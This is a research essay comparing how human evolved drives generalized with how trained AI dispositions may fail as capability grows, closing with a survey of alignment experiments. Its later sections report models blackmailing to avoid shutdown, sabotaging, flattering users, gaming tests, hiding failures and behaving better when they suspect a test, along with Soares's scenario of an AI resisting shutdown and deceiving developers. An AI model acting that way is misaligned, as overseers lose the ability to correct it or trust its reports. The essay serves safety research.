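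The verdicts on status seeking and the wish for children matter most, because these are the only two drives that depend heavily on learning and are loosely tied to perception. Both verdicts are open to dispute. Hanson argues in *We Moderns Are Status-Mad* that people's sense of their own rank has severely misfired. A commenter on *Some possible examples of misgeneralization of status* objects that Tyre counted the cases where people's motives match status but, for fitness, counted the cases where they don't. The commenter gives examples of motives that don't match status, such as fans who attach themselves to Taylor Swift or LeBron James from a distance. The verdict on children is disputable because many adults expect to have fewer than they want.

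If we count both of these drives as failures, the pattern changes completely. The two drives that rely most on learning then count as failures, and a loose tie to perception seems to make a drive less likely to generalize. Abstractness becomes the best of the four predictors, since all three drives with concrete targets generalized and only one of the other five did. Changing any one of the doubtful feature scores has a much smaller effect.

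### How little eight cases can prove

Suppose four of the eight drives score high on some feature, and those four generalized while the other four misfired. There are 70 ways to choose four drives out of eight, so if the feature were unrelated to the outcome, the chance of a perfect match would be 1/70, or about 0.014. This is the calculation behind Fisher's exact test. Ronald Fisher introduced it with the example of a woman who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into a cup first, to be tested with eight cups, four of each kind.

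Researchers usually call a result significant if the probability of getting it by chance is below 0.05. Testing four features gives four chances of a lucky match, so the usual correction divides that threshold by four, to 0.0125. Even the perfect match has a probability slightly above 0.0125.

A single exception would make the result much weaker. If one of the low-scoring drives had also generalized, there would be five successes, and four drives picked at random would all be successes in 5 of the 70 possible choices, a probability of 0.071.

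The actual table is less informative than either of these examples because only two drives misfire. The probability of picking out exactly those two by chance is 1/28, or 0.036, so even a feature that fitted perfectly would fail the test. For social reinforcement, the probability that four drives chosen at random would all have held up is 15/70, or 0.21. Each feature also has three levels, which a scorer can group in two ways (low against the rest, or high against the rest), and this makes a lucky match more likely.

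Fisher's calculation also assumes that knowing the outcome didn't influence the scores. Anyone scoring the sweet tooth already knows how it turned out.

### Features that go together

The two drives least tied to perception also involve the most learning and a lot of social reinforcement. If they generalized to modern conditions, any of these three features could be the reason. The features occur together because a drive that responds to whatever other people admire must involve learning, and a drive that depends heavily on learning is unlikely to have only fixed cues.

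To separate the features, researchers would need drives that combine them in unusual ways. Avoiding a food that once made you ill is a good candidate, because it depends on learning but not on anyone's approval. It also shows that a single score for learning can hide differences in which cues an animal learns from. Rats tend to connect sickness with a food's taste, but in an experiment that Kenrick and colleagues describe, quail learned more readily to avoid a food by its appearance. Quail would therefore be more likely than rats to avoid a new food that looked the same but tasted different, although both species can learn.

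The drives may not be independent cases either. A reader of Hanson's post mentions a hypothesis that people who feel low in status switch from eating when hungry to eating whenever they see food. If that is right, appetite fails partly because of the drive for status. Two drives can also share a mechanism, as helping siblings and avoiding them as mates seem to, so a single change could make both fail.

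### Splitting and lumping

Researchers don't agree on how to count drives. Maslow grouped sexual desire with hunger, and put romance, friendship and family affection together. Kenrick and colleagues separated the last three because they solve different problems and follow different rules. For example, parents accept giving their children far more than they get back, but the same imbalance could end a friendship.

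Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, collected 161 motives and grouped them by how similar people judged them to be. The groups form a hierarchy with three broad categories at the top and nine below them. Earlier lists had ranged from 5 motives to 135. The number of drives in a comparison can therefore vary widely, depending on how finely someone divides them.

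dynomight's score of 9.5 for bodily needs shows what lumping can hide, because it combines thirst with appetite. Similarly, parenting combines caring for children with wanting to have them, and only the wish for children has a doubtful verdict.

Splitting one drive into two can make the evidence seem stronger without adding any. In the table of eight drives, both misfires are among the five with a tight tie to perception. If the tie made no difference, this would happen by chance with probability 10/28, or 0.36. Counting the appetites for sugar and fat separately would turn two misfires into three and lower the probability to 0.24. Adding fear of heights and fear of spiders to the original eight would instead raise it to 0.47, because both fears still protect people and have a tight tie to perception.

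Splitting a drive into two can also change how it scores. Kenrick and colleagues distinguish status gained through physical threat from prestige, which people freely give to those with useful skills. A man who threatens his coworkers today is more likely to lose his job than to gain their deference, while a skilled surgeon still wins respect. The drive for status might therefore be two drives, only one of which generalized to modern conditions.

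Fear of snakes scores well if its target is defined as avoiding snakebites. It would score worse as part of a general fear of deadly things, since many people who dread snakes are relaxed in cars. Every drive has to be defined at the same level of detail, or a scorer can inflate the success rate by dividing successes into several drives and combining failures into one.

### Rival predictors

Features of the drive may matter less than changes in the environment around it. The next table scores the same eight drives on three possible explanations.

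| Drive | How much its conditions changed | Whether someone profits from a substitute | Whether experience gives timely correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirst | Little | No | Yes |
| Appetite for sweet and fatty food | Much | Yes | No |
| Fear of snakes | Little | No | Seldom |
| Aversion to siblings as mates | Little | No | No |
| Sexual desire | Much | Yes | No |
| Wish for children | Much | Hardly | Often too late |
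| Care of one's children | Some | Hardly | Yes |
| Status seeking | Much | Yes | Partly |

dynomight thinks we should judge evolution's success relative to how much the environment has changed. A stronger version of this idea is the Savanna Principle, proposed by Satoshi Kanazawa in 2004. It predicts that the human brain will struggle with conditions unlike those of the African savanna where our ancestors lived. Egeland objects that this can't explain how well people have done in so many new environments since the last ice age.

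The Savanna Principle also can't explain why drives in the same place turn out differently. Thirst and appetite operate in the same city, equally far from the savanna, but only appetite misfires. The change in conditions therefore has to be measured separately for each drive. Conditions changed a lot for four of the eight drives, including both that are currently judged to misfire. If the other two, status seeking and the wish for children, also misfire, the amount of change perfectly separates the drives that misfire from those that don't.

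That is less impressive because the scores for change are not independent of the verdicts. Knowing that appetite misfires can lead a scorer to say that its conditions changed a lot. A better measure would compare how often the cue appeared with the target in ancestral conditions and how often it does now, estimating both without looking at how people fare.

Food companies provide the clearest evidence that imitating a cue can be profitable. Kiowa County Press' *Tobacco company-owned food brands more 'tempting' than competitors* reports that, from 1988 to 2001, American foods from tobacco-owned companies were 80% more likely than other foods to have a hyperpalatable combination of carbohydrate and sodium, and 29% more likely to have one of fat and sodium. One of the researchers says in the University of Kansas' *Study Shows Food from Tobacco-owned brands more 'hyperpalatable' than competitors'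 food* that these data can't establish what the companies intended.

*How Big Tobacco Helped Shape the Design of Ultra-Processed Foods* (Colliver, 2026) describes a study of Lunchables, packaged children's meals that were still in development when Philip Morris acquired General Foods in 1985. Internal documents show that the company used its cigarette research, along with flavor engineering and behavioral science, to make the meals appeal to children.

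Profit from substitutes may help cause a drive to fail, but it may mainly be a sign that the drive was easy to fool. Companies look for drives that they can satisfy cheaply without delivering the target. Drinks companies also make money from thirst, but their products have to contain water, because a customer who was still thirsty would buy something else.

People can also deliberately get a drive's reward without the result it evolved to produce. dynomight attributes much of evolution's failure to human intelligence, which lets us work out how to do this. This explanation fits contraception better than counterfeiting does.

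But people don't accept every substitute. A commenter on dynomight's post suggests that most people would happily eat calorie-free candy but would be horrified by an imitation child or an AI friend, and guesses that people evolved a general resistance to substitutes for the most important things. The claim about friends is too strong, since companion chatbots already have millions of users. The claim about children is more plausible, but people may reject imitation children only because nobody has made a convincing one.

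The third rival is corrective feedback, which is missing from many of the traps that *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes. In the table, both misfires lack timely correction, but so does aversion to siblings, which still works because most families provide the old cues. Feedback seems to matter mainly after a cue has stopped working.

Learning theory suggested that a drive holds up if its cue still goes with its target or if experience can correct it in time. This rule fits thirst, appetite, fear of snakes, sexual aversion to siblings, sexual desire and care of one's children. It may also fit status seeking, if people notice when colleagues stop respecting them. The wish for children is harder to place because it depends more on understanding what a child is than on any cue. The rule's basis in theory is a reason to take it seriously, but it can fit many results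 because either condition is enough, and these eight drives were already familiar when it was formulated.

### A better comparison

In a better study, researchers would choose the drives and word their targets before looking at modern outcomes. They could start with the list of motives that Talevich and colleagues compiled, but would have to remove motives with no plausible ancestral target, such as financial success. They should also write a broader and a narrower version of each target and check whether the results agree.

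One panel of raters would then score the features from descriptions of how each drive works. Another would judge whether people in a given society still secure each drive's target, using figures on outcomes such as health, injuries and friendships. Neither panel would see the other's scores or know which features the study was testing. Complete blinding is impossible because every rater knows that people overeat sugar, but the descriptions could at least leave out the drive's name, and the study could report how often raters disagreed.

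The study would need far more than eight drives. Suppose half of all drives score high on a feature, and 80% of those generalize, compared with 50% of the rest. Even to detect this large effect, a study would need roughly 90 independent drives for an 80% chance of success at the 0.0125 threshold. Humans may not have that many. Researchers could raise the count by splitting drives more finely, but the resulting drives might not be independent.

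Comparing societies would help with part of the problem. *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 15,915 people about seven motives, including status, self-protection and care for relatives. Average scores for status varied widely. In the first wave, for example, they were 5.08 in China and 3.91 in Chile.

These data measure how much people care about a goal, so they suit the pursuit yardstick. Researchers would have to add data on outcomes, because someone who agrees with the statement "I avoid places and people that might carry diseases" may still catch the flu every winter. They would also need more representative samples. Pick and colleagues used convenience samples that included many university students, and the average age in the first wave was 24.

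Seven motives in 42 countries make 294 combinations, but these are not independent tests. A drive's tie to perception is probably much the same in Senegal as in Sweden, so adding countries does little to test whether that feature matters. A comparison of societies could best test social reinforcement and the conditions in the rival explanations, such as contraception and cheap sugar, because these vary between countries.

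Pick and colleagues collected their second wave of surveys in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 19 countries took part in both waves. Researchers could also test whether concern about disease rose most in the countries where infections rose most, although the participants differed between waves.

The most convincing test would be to score the drives before a change has had its effect. For example, companion chatbots are spreading now, and raters could use the features of the drive for friendship to predict whether it will misfire. Ten years later, researchers could compare that prediction with how many friends people have and how lonely they are.

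## Turning the contrasts into predictions about AI

Much of the interest in how well human drives generalized comes from people who worry about AI. Gains in capability bring a model's trained dispositions into new situations, just as human intelligence brought old drives into modern life. If the model's abilities carry over to those situations better than its dispositions do, it may skillfully pursue something its developers never intended.

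### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares predicted that an AI system will at some point master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training for its most skilled feats. He called this change a "sharp left turn" and expected the system's *alignment*, the match between its goals and what its developers want, to fail at the same time.

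Soares's main analogy is with human evolution. People can now work out how eating and sex spread their genes, but coming to understand genetic fitness did not make them want it.

According to Soares, many different tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same simple logic underlies all of them. He compares this to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. He sees no similar well for the goals developers prefer, because accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal.

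Capability may also undermine dispositions directly. A system can usually achieve more if nobody switches it off, so one that plans well has a reason to resist shutdown, whatever its goal. Soares imagines developers who train an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games and conclude that alignment is easy. In this scenario, once the AI becomes far more capable, it tries to avoid shutdown and deceives the developers when that helps.

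The argument depends mostly on this last step. If nothing pulls a system toward good goals, that alone doesn't remove the good dispositions it already has. A reason to resist shutdown could remove them, but Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, noted in a 2025 talk that this reason arises in systems that pursue long-term outcomes tenaciously and creatively. Whether training produces such systems is a separate question.

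### Whether AI training resembles evolution

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities took off because culture began to preserve learning that had been lost when each person died. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Once culture let people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, each generation handed down the equivalent of about 120,000 adjustments for every evolutionary step. AI developers have no comparable loss to recover, because they use most of their computing power to train one large model.

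Pope also objects to treating modern humans as an old system in a new environment, because each person learns from birth, so someone who grows up among supermarkets is the product of a new training run. The objection is strong for drives that depend on learning, such as the pursuit of status. It is weaker for the sweet tooth, because children today inherit much the same liking for sugar as Pleistocene children did, and that inherited liking faces conditions it didn't evolve in. Pope's earlier essay *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* recommends looking at how individual people acquire their values, since this has happened a great many times and human evolution only once.

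In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the dispute, Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but a different comparison still worries him. He imagines a designer called Ev who, unlike evolution, can plan her design. She builds humans 100,000 years ago, tests them in Africa, gives them drives that work well there, and then leaves them alone until 2025. When she returns, she is surprised to find people eating ice cream, exploring video games and taking Ozempic because they dislike the hunger she gave them.

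Humans created the conditions that surprised Ev by coming up with ideas, judging which ones made sense and building on those. Byrnes thinks Pope explains how people pass on ideas but neglects the judging and building, which took people far beyond anything they had learned from others. An AI that could do all of this would keep creating situations that nobody had trained it for. In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available models couldn't yet do all of this to any significant degree. AI has since proved long-standing conjectures, so that assessment is probably out of date, at least for mathematics.

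Ev was also absent for 100,000 years, whereas developers can check a model often and retrain it when something goes wrong. Byrnes considers this difference important, but he doubts that people will stay involved at every step once AI systems can make progress without them.

Developers also choose what to reward. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares developers, who usually train AI models by gradient descent, with dog breeders. Breeders decide which behavior counts as success, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. But according to the essay, dogs with superhuman intelligence might still replace us with owners who suited them better. Developers can also reward the wrong thing, as when a model learns to confirm users' delusions because training rewarded it for being enjoyable to talk to.

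In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the same dispute, the pessimist replies that these differences don't matter, because selection favored fitness and still produced creatures whose motives contain no trace of it. This example shows that a system needn't want what its training rewarded, but not how often that mismatch occurs, which could depend heavily on the differences between evolution and AI training.

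### Concepts that a model already has

As Turner argued, a genome has no obvious way to locate a learned concept in the brain. A language model, however, learns about kindness from human writing before anyone fine-tunes it. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used* suggests that developers can therefore increase a model's kindness with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers). On this view, fine-tuning strengthens whatever inside the model produced the rewarded answer, so a model that gave a kind answer by simulating a kind character becomes more likely to simulate that character.

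But a clever model might give the same answer because it predicts that raters will approve, and training would then strengthen that reasoning. The essay therefore recommends training dispositions first, while the model is too limited to reason this way, and raising its capability afterward. Fine-tuning may be too late to train these dispositions. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning quickly erases behavior learned in fine-tuning, while behavior learned in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is much more robust.

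A commenter objected that our ancestors did have a concept very close to fitness, since they could count their grandchildren. Evolution still didn't make that count their main motive, so having the right concept isn't sufficient. Training might not fail in the same way, because genes influence a person's concepts only through a long chain of development, while training directly adjusts the numbers that encode a model's concepts.

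Another commenter warned of "pseudo-kindness", such as a tendency to write whatever the user would rate as kind. In training, this might be indistinguishable from kindness, just as Hanson's two ways of recognizing water were for our ancestors. A pseudo-kind model would behave differently from a kind one once it found a way to get high ratings without being kind.

Some optimists go further and expect alignment to generalize better than capabilities. Byrnes summarizes their reasoning with an example: he has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. On this view, people can teach an AI preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes replies that a preference may cover a new situation, but the AI may still abandon it after rethinking what it wants. Carlsmith adds that imperfect dispositions need not lead to disaster, because an AI may behave strangely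 on some unfamiliar inputs but not on the ones that matter, or may do so without trying to gain power.

### Whether evolution succeeded

Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* rejects the premise that evolution failed to align humans. It argues that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we might find the ruins of cities built by clever dinosaurs that then died out. The lack of such ruins is only weak evidence against this, because we would also find none if hardly any species had ever become that intelligent.

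A commenter made the more basic objection that selection doesn't favor large populations. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 1% more children than their neighbors but lowers everyone's fertility by 2% as it becomes common. The gene spreads even as the population shrinks. Selection raises a gene's share of the population, and few people try to maximize their own genes' share.

The objection is right about selection, though Cannell replies that humans count as a success by any reasonable measure. *The evolution argument sucks* adds that if our distant ancestors had felt a stronger drive to reproduce, fewer people might be alive in 2026, because other activities did so much to increase human numbers. If so, a designer who wanted many humans would have done well to give them other motives too. An AI could likewise produce the results its developers want without valuing them for their own sake,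 but the developers would still need to know which of its dispositions will last.

### From drives to trained dispositions

For example, developers might train a programming assistant to tell users when its work has failed. The target of this disposition is for users to know the true state of the work.

In AI, the counterpart of an abstract target is a disposition built on a principle instead of a surface pattern. An assistant that has learned a pattern might report a failure whenever an error message appears. One that has learned the principle would also report that it had deleted a test to remove the error message. The comparison is loose because abstractness describes what a human drive is for, while both assistants have the same target and differ in what they learned. The scores for human drives also give little reason to favor either assistant. The case for principles rests more on AI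 experiments. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that showing a model good reasoning worked better than showing it good behavior alone.

Lifetime learning corresponds to continued learning after release. A model whose weights stay fixed can still learn within a conversation, but it doesn't keep those lessons unless something stores them. The comparison fails for inborn traits, because people learn throughout life from rewards that evolution gave them, whereas a model's original dispositions are themselves learned, and developers can change the reward whenever they like.

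The AI counterpart of social reinforcement is approval from users or other AI agents. Disapproval can hurt a person immediately, and many people want approval wherever they go. But a user's thanks has no lasting effect on a model unless someone uses it in training. Approval also comes from whoever is using the model, and some users prefer flattery to bad news.

In an AI, the counterpart of a drive's tie to perception is dependence on signs of the training setting, such as a chat format, a particular name for the AI or wording that sounds like an exam. Kutasov and colleagues found that one model behaved worse in a test scenario when the AI in it had an unfamiliar name. The analogy is loose mainly because sweetness used to indicate nourishing food, while a chat format never indicated whether a user needed the truth. A model's reliance on such signs is also an accident of its training data,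 so developers may be able to remove it by varying the data, which nobody can do with a newborn's taste for sugar.

### Four predictions and a rival

To compare versions of the assistant, we need a measure of how much of the disposition survives. Let H be the share of its failures that the assistant reports. Then

S = H(unfamiliar work, after the capability gain) / H(familiar work, before it).

If the assistant reports 90% of its failures at first and 63% later, S is 0.70. Each prediction below requires a difference in S of at least 0.1. That threshold is arbitrary, but researchers should choose one before they see the results.

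| Feature | Versions to compare | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle or surface pattern | Examples of honest reports with reasons; the same examples without | Reasons raise S | S is no higher with reasons |
| Continued learning | Learns from completing new tasks; stays fixed | Learning raises S | The fixed version does as well or better |
| Approval | Learns from completing tasks and from users' ratings; learns from completing tasks only | Ratings raise S | Ratings make no difference or lower S |
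| Signs of the training setting | All examples in one format; examples in many formats | One format lowers S, but only where that format is absent | S is equal where the format is absent, or just as low where it is present |
| Corrective feedback (the rival) | Learns from completing tasks and from later checks on whether users knew the truth; learns from completing tasks only | The checks raise S by more than any of the four features changes it | Any of the four makes as large a difference |

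The prediction about continued learning will probably fail. An assistant that is rewarded for appearing to complete tasks may learn to hide its failures, much as gannets learned to follow fishing boats that gave them poor food. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), some simple learners lost the behavior they had learned from humans when later training rewarded only task completion, while learners that continued to replay their earlier experience kept it.

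Approval could have either effect, depending on when users give it. Users often rate an answer before they can tell whether it is true, so they may reward a confident claim of success. If they rate it a week later, after using it, their approval is closer to corrective feedback. An experiment should therefore fix the time of rating in advance, or researchers could attribute to approval an effect that came from users having better information.

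The rival prediction has the clearest theoretical basis, because learning helped animals only to the extent that its feedback reflected the drive's target. If it is right, developers should worry less about how they first instill a disposition and more about whether later training can detect when that disposition fails.

The prediction about signs is conditional because human drives tied closely to perception still worked when their cues did. Likewise, a model trained in only one chat format might stay honest indefinitely in that format. Comparing the versions only in new formats would test only half of the prediction.

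### An experiment to test them

Pope proposed a simple way to look for conflicts between alignment and capability. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and suggested picking one of each and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective. He expected few serious conflicts. But he considered it riskier for AIs to refine their own training data, which could gradually move them away from human values.

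A more decisive version would keep the capability gain the same and vary the features of one disposition. Researchers would train identical copies of a small model to report their failures. One copy would see examples without reasons and in many formats. A second would see the same examples with reasons, and a third would see them all in one format. The researchers would add neutral text where needed to equalize the amount of training material. All copies would have to reach the same H on familiar work, because otherwise the one with the strongest disposition might show a larger drop only because it started higher.

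The researchers would then train every copy with the same reinforcement learning on difficult programming problems, rewarding it only for solving them. Next, they would simulate releasing the copies into unfamiliar work, such as bookkeeping. To test the effects of learning, they would make four duplicates of the first copy. One would stay fixed, and the others would learn from task completion alone, from completion plus users' ratings, or from completion plus later checks. Finally, they would give all the versions the same new tasks, some of them designed to fail.

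Parts of this design already exist. Jagadeesh and colleagues gave two models identical data for 95% of their training and varied only the rest. In a toy experiment on cheese preferences, Anthropic gave models the same fine-tuning examples but different reasons for them, and the models generalized differently. Neither experiment followed this training with a large capability gain. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) lists as an open question whether alignment survives later reinforcement learning aimed at capability. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that little is known about how a whole sequence of training stages shapes a model's final values.

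Researchers can repeat a training run, unlike human evolution. Suppose S varies between otherwise identical training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. With four runs of each version, researchers would often miss a true difference of 0.1. With 16 runs of each, they would detect it about 80% of the time. Six versions would need 96 runs, which is practical only for small models. Researchers could also combine features in ways that human drives do not, for example by teaching a principle in a single format.

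Several controls would make the results easier to interpret. A weak model may fail to report a mistake because it didn't notice it, so the researchers should count only unreported mistakes that the model can identify when asked separately. A capable model may recognize a test and behave better than usual, so some tasks should look like ordinary work. A copy with no honesty training should also go through the later stages. If the later checks made that copy just as honest, they would be teaching honesty rather than preserving it. Testing each copy on unfamiliar work before the capability gain would show how much of the loss of honesty came from the new setting alone.

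A good result in small models might not persuade Soares, who said in advance that he wouldn't be reassured if language models answered moral questions as well as they answer other questions. But he could imagine changing his mind if AI systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. The researchers should therefore measure S after each of several stages of capability training. If S fell gradually, developers could estimate how much capability they could add before retraining the disposition, but if it stayed near 1 and then collapsed, earlier measurements would have given no warning.

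## What AI training experiments and successive models show

Most experiments on how well trained dispositions persist date from 2026, and most test only part of the predictions. Many put a model in unfamiliar situations without making it more capable, or train it further on something other than a hard new skill. Few both make a model more capable and put it in unfamiliar situations.

### Reasons and demonstrations

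In 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude models and other companies' models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues then trained one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, on different datasets and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime when a test gave it the chance. Dataset sizes are in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

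| Training set | Size in tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training a model on examples of an AI passing up chances to misbehave helped only a little, even though those chances were much like the ones in the tests. To get examples that included reasons, the researchers told the model to be transparent and to respect human decisions while it wrote its responses, then deleted those instructions before training on the results. The new responses tended to discuss what would be right, whereas the old ones often just ignored the opportunity to misbehave.

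The advice set looks least like the tests. In it, a user has the dilemma and the AI only gives an opinion, while in the tests the AI has to act. A model trained on the advice set still did as well on the tests as one trained on a set 28 times larger that resembled them, and it did better on a broader automated check for misbehavior.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the reasons, because the quality of the responses improved at the same time. Claude rewrote every answer in the advice set to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that rewriting, misbehavior was 19%, hardly better than with no training. The unrewritten answers were also advice about ethics and probably contained some reasoning, so giving reasons can't have been enough.

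Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, made a fairer comparison by controlling for length. They wrote three documents containing the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. They trained each model on many synthetic texts about one of the documents, then fine-tuned it on examples.

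Both longer documents reduced misbehavior in the dilemmas. Explanations worked better than subrules mainly at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a rule to excuse a harmful action. In one model this happened 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In another, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Because subrules also helped, some of the benefit of explanations seems to come from saying more about what a rule covers.

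The advantage of teaching a model reasons for its rules may also disappear when later training rewards breaking them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained copies of a small OpenAI model on five rules. One copy learned no reason for the rules, one learned that its constitution assigned them, and one learned to derive four of them from the fifth, which was to support America. After the researchers rewarded the copies for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems, all three were about equally harmful.

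However, the model in that experiment learned an odd reason to avoid harm, namely that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. That reason explains little about why harm is bad. Khursheed and colleagues also trained each version only once, so they could have missed a modest difference.

Models also seem to need examples of a principle to follow it reliably. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) had models choose ships for a fictional trading company under a charter with seven rules. The models read about all seven, but their fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. They learned those five almost perfectly. One model followed the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy that had never read the charter. For a second model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

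These results support the prediction that reasons help a disposition carry over to unfamiliar situations, at least when examples accompany them. No one has yet tested whether the advantage lasts through a large capability gain.

### Signs of the training setting

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that a model can learn the wrong cue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent's skill at getting past obstacles generalized but its goal did not, and it often ignored the coin and ran to the end. Putting the coin in random places in 2% of the training levels removed much of the problem.

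Language models can depend on the chat format in a similar way. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all the training against harmful behavior used conversations without tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it left gaps once models could send emails and take other actions. The researchers therefore added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to the same harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, yet its behavior in the dilemmas improved faster. The effect was small, but it can't have come from new topics, because the requests were the same.

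Khursheed and colleagues found a similar gap between formats. They trained models in coding environments that rewarded cheating, while also rewarding the models for following their rules in short conversations, including a rule against gaming tests. The models cheated on code as much as before, but on written tasks unlike the coding ones, they cheated only about half as often as a model that had never learned the rules.

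A more worrying cue is any sign that a situation might be a test. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its blackmail scenario was real. The model blackmailed someone in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. This correlation may not be causal, because whatever led the model to think the scenario was real could also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic tested causation more directly in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal activity associated with recognizing tests, and the model then misbehaved more in some scenarios.

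Comparisons like these get harder as models come to suspect in every case that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

One way around this is to test models on material from ordinary use. Jagadeesh and colleagues did so in 16 of the 53 outside tests they gave a model trained on beneficial traits. It beat a comparison model on 14 of the 16, by an average of 3.6 percentage points, while the average gain across all 53 tests was 9.1 points. Some of the improvement therefore seems to be real, but the smaller gain on ordinary material could mean that recognizing tests inflated the other results, or just that the 16 tests measured different things.

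CoinRun and the tool experiment support the prediction that a disposition trained in only one format fails where that format is absent. The other half of the prediction, that the disposition persists wherever the format is present even as capability increases, remains untested.

### Approval from users and other agents

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and said this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Trials with users before the release had looked good, as we would expect if people like being flattered. The update contained other changes, so this wasn't a controlled experiment.

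Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a cleaner control. They trained one model on the same conversations they had used to teach beneficial traits, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did no better than the comparison model on any of ten outside tests of alignment and health advice, while rewarding the traits themselves produced significant gains on seven. The rewards came from automated graders rather than users, but rewarding answers for being helpful in general apparently doesn't teach a model the same things as rewarding honesty or caution specifically.

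Training models to be warmer and more empathetic can also make them more sycophantic and more prone to error, according to work cited in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026).

Other AI agents don't seem to be a dependable source of disapproval. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Letting them criticize one another didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did. A human team might react the same way, since shared criticism can leave no one in particular responsible.

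The GPT-4o episode weakens the prediction that users' ratings help a disposition survive, at least for ratings given immediately. Delayed ratings remain untested. The study of teams is about how agents behave together and doesn't test how approval during training affects them.

### What later training does to a disposition

Kutasov and colleagues checked whether their gains lasted by giving further reinforcement learning to several versions of a smaller Claude model, some of which had been trained on documents about the constitution. Those versions started ahead of the others and stayed ahead. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged.

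OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) comes closer to a test of capability gains. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had found that the effects of such training persisted through later fine-tuning. The researchers then trained all three copies with reinforcement learning on math, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

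On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order. In realistic conversations and tasks with tools, the difference between the copy that had read about well-behaved AIs and the one that had read about badly behaved AIs mostly disappeared. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs did better.

In the same experiment, scores improved during reinforcement learning on every conversation test except the one for blackmail, even though nothing in the training rewarded good conduct. This is slight evidence against Soares's expectation that alignment fails as capability grows, though a model of this size is far less capable than those he had in mind.

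Plaut found more persistence in agents. For *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), he trained four small models to avoid harmful mistakes when using simulated tools, such as deleting important files to free up disk space. He then trained them to be helpful. If A is the safety score after safety training alone, B the score after helpfulness training alone and C the score after both in that order, the share of the safety gain that persists is

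(C − B)/(A − B).

With invented scores of 2.5, 1.0 and 2.2, this would be 1.2/1.5, or 80%. The actual average was 84%. However, safer models were consistently less helpful, and no training order produced a model that was clearly better at both safety and helpfulness. Part of what persisted may have been a general reluctance to act.

Even training on a harmless subject can weaken a disposition. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that were later trained on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Prompts designed to get around their refusals worked about 2% of the time before this training and 20% to 60% of the time afterward. Mixing in 3,000 examples from the original safety training, about 5% of the total, brought the rate back to about 2%.

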